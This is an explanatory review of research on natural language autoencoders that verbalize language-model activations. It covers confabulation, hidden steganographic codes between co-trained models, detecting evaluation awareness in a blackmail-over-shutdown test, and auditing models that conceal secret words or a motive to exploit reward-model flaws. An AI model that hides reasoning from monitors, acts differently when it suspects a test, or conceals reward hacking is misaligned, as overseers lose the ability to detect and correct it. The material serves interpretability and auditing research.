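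*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which claims in a description affect the reconstruction. It changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a similar check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The general topic therefore seems to affect the reconstruction much more than the details do.

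Chalnev's descriptions have the same weakness. The second model used them to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they turned a story about Alice giving apples to Bob into one about Sarah giving away marbles. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe always identified the first digit of the answer from the activation. The descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time, and none of the 50 gave the full answer. The decoder had not learned in training to put this available information into words.

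A summary of the input can also earn a high reward. Chalnev points out that a decoder could reproduce the original prompt, which would be text inversion. Reconstruction would then be easy because the second model is itself a version of the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes found whole sentences from the input in their verbalizer's descriptions. The verbalizer can't copy every input in full, because it writes fewer than 500 tokens and its training included longer texts. But it can still summarise them, which is close to what the warm start taught it to do.

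### How often the descriptions are wrong

Researchers call these invented details confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured them by checking claims about the input text, because claims about the subject's thinking can't be checked against a known answer. For Opus 4.6, Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check their conclusions with other methods.

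Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, later repeated the method on three smaller open models. In each one, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. The difference from Anthropic's result may be due to model size, the amount of training or how each team graded claims.

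Descriptions can be useful even when most of their claims are unsupported. A model that saw only the released autoencoders' descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example from a Qwen autoencoder, the text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The description included three wrong names, but a reader could still tell that the text was about someone's real name.

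Lek and colleagues compared claims only with the text before the activation, so an unsupported claim may still be true of the subject. For example, an accurate claim about what the subject planned to write next could count as unsupported.

#### The reconstructor as a fact-checker

The reconstructor is only a weak check for false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on. Removing false claims related to the topic also did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, so the errors that look most believable are the hardest to find this way.

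This fits the earlier finding that a reconstructor is poor at detecting a single altered claim. However, Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If many of the claims were already false before they were altered, the test often compared one false claim with another, and the reconstructor may be somewhat better at recognising true claims than that result suggests.

#### A richer training signal

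Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose four activations of length 1 are equally likely and point right, left, up and down. If a description narrows them down to right or left, a reconstructor that guesses "right" has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for providing this information.

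In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help remove noise from a copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description that narrows the answer to right or left is enough to identify it as right, so the description now receives a reward. The table gives the percentage of claims that the input text contradicted or did not support.

| Subject | Standard method | Flow-NLA |
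|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, but well over half of its claims remained unsupported. Its reward still depends on the activation alone and does not check claims against the text.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a form of steganography, a code hidden in ordinary text that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE more, but both edits also remove information. Denamganaï likewise found that rewording a description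 barely affected the reconstruction.

These tests can rule out codes that depend on exact wording or order, but not a code in which "Sarah" regularly stands for Alice, because a French translation would still contain "Sarah". Dingeto found codes of this type in a small artificial setting where every fact about the input was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor depended much less on the false statements but still depended on the true ones. Nobody has shown that the large autoencoders use such codes, but testing them with an independent reconstructor would be more informative than paraphrasing.

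Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject model so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. This worked well in the artificial setting and partly on a small pretrained model. But it requires correct labels for those facts, so it loses the main advantage of reconstruction, which is training without labels.

### Evaluation awareness

The most prominent use of these autoencoders is to detect evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, it declines without saying that it suspects a test, but a description of its activations includes the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

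Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 it never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in conversations with real users.

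Nobody can look up whether Opus believed it was being tested. The researchers instead changed how likely it was to believe this and checked whether the measure followed:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where the measured rate was low.
- They pushed the model's activations toward or away from a representation of being tested. The measure rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations.
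- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in each, although several of the changes were within the noise.

The measure moved as predicted even in transcripts where the model almost never voiced suspicion, so the descriptions seem to contain information missing from the model's own words, but it is less clear what that information is. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. A model could represent the format of an exam question without concluding that it was being tested.

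The obvious comparison for the autoencoder is direct questioning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a follow-up such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" might also work, but they prefer the autoencoder because a follow-up lets the subject draw conclusions it had not drawn earlier and relies on it to answer honestly. These are good reasons, but they do not show how much the autoencoder adds to direct questioning. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected evaluation awareness less often than the subject voiced it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long.

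### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

Another experiment tested whether the content of a description affects behaviour. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did.

The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the subject's activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting words it contained. In a similar experiment with a rhyming couplet, changing a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time.

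Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice of number, but they do not accept that this state must be a belief. The subject may just be responding as it would to a prompt that announced a penalty. The experiment is better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer, since researchers could have written both descriptions by hand. The effect is also fragile. Opus's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

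### Secrets stored in the weights

Text inversion is a smaller concern when the secret appears nowhere in the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied Taboo models, which conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model and had an autoencoder describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results on Taboo models not used in that training. Reconstruction can therefore reveal a fact that the subject model conceals, without any label that names it.

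Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested an auditing agent on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. Without access to the training data, the agent discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and had the same knowledge, so some of what it reported may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. Starting the verbalizer from the original Haiku would help distinguish these two sources.

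### Autoencoders compared with reading the transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked their autoencoders' progress with five evaluations, but they say a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of them. The scores are useful for comparing autoencoders, but they don't show that a description reveals more than the input text does.

*Would this change your answer?*, which shares several authors with the autoencoder paper, made that comparison. Neither the autoencoder nor the Activation Oracle helped an agent predict the effects of changes to the prompt when the agent had read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with agents based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6%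 of the changes that mattered.

Most of the behaviours in that study were simple, such as coding mistakes, and autoencoders may be more useful for behaviours like deliberate concealment. Anthropic uses them for such cases in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies lack a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript, and recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until experiments confirm them.
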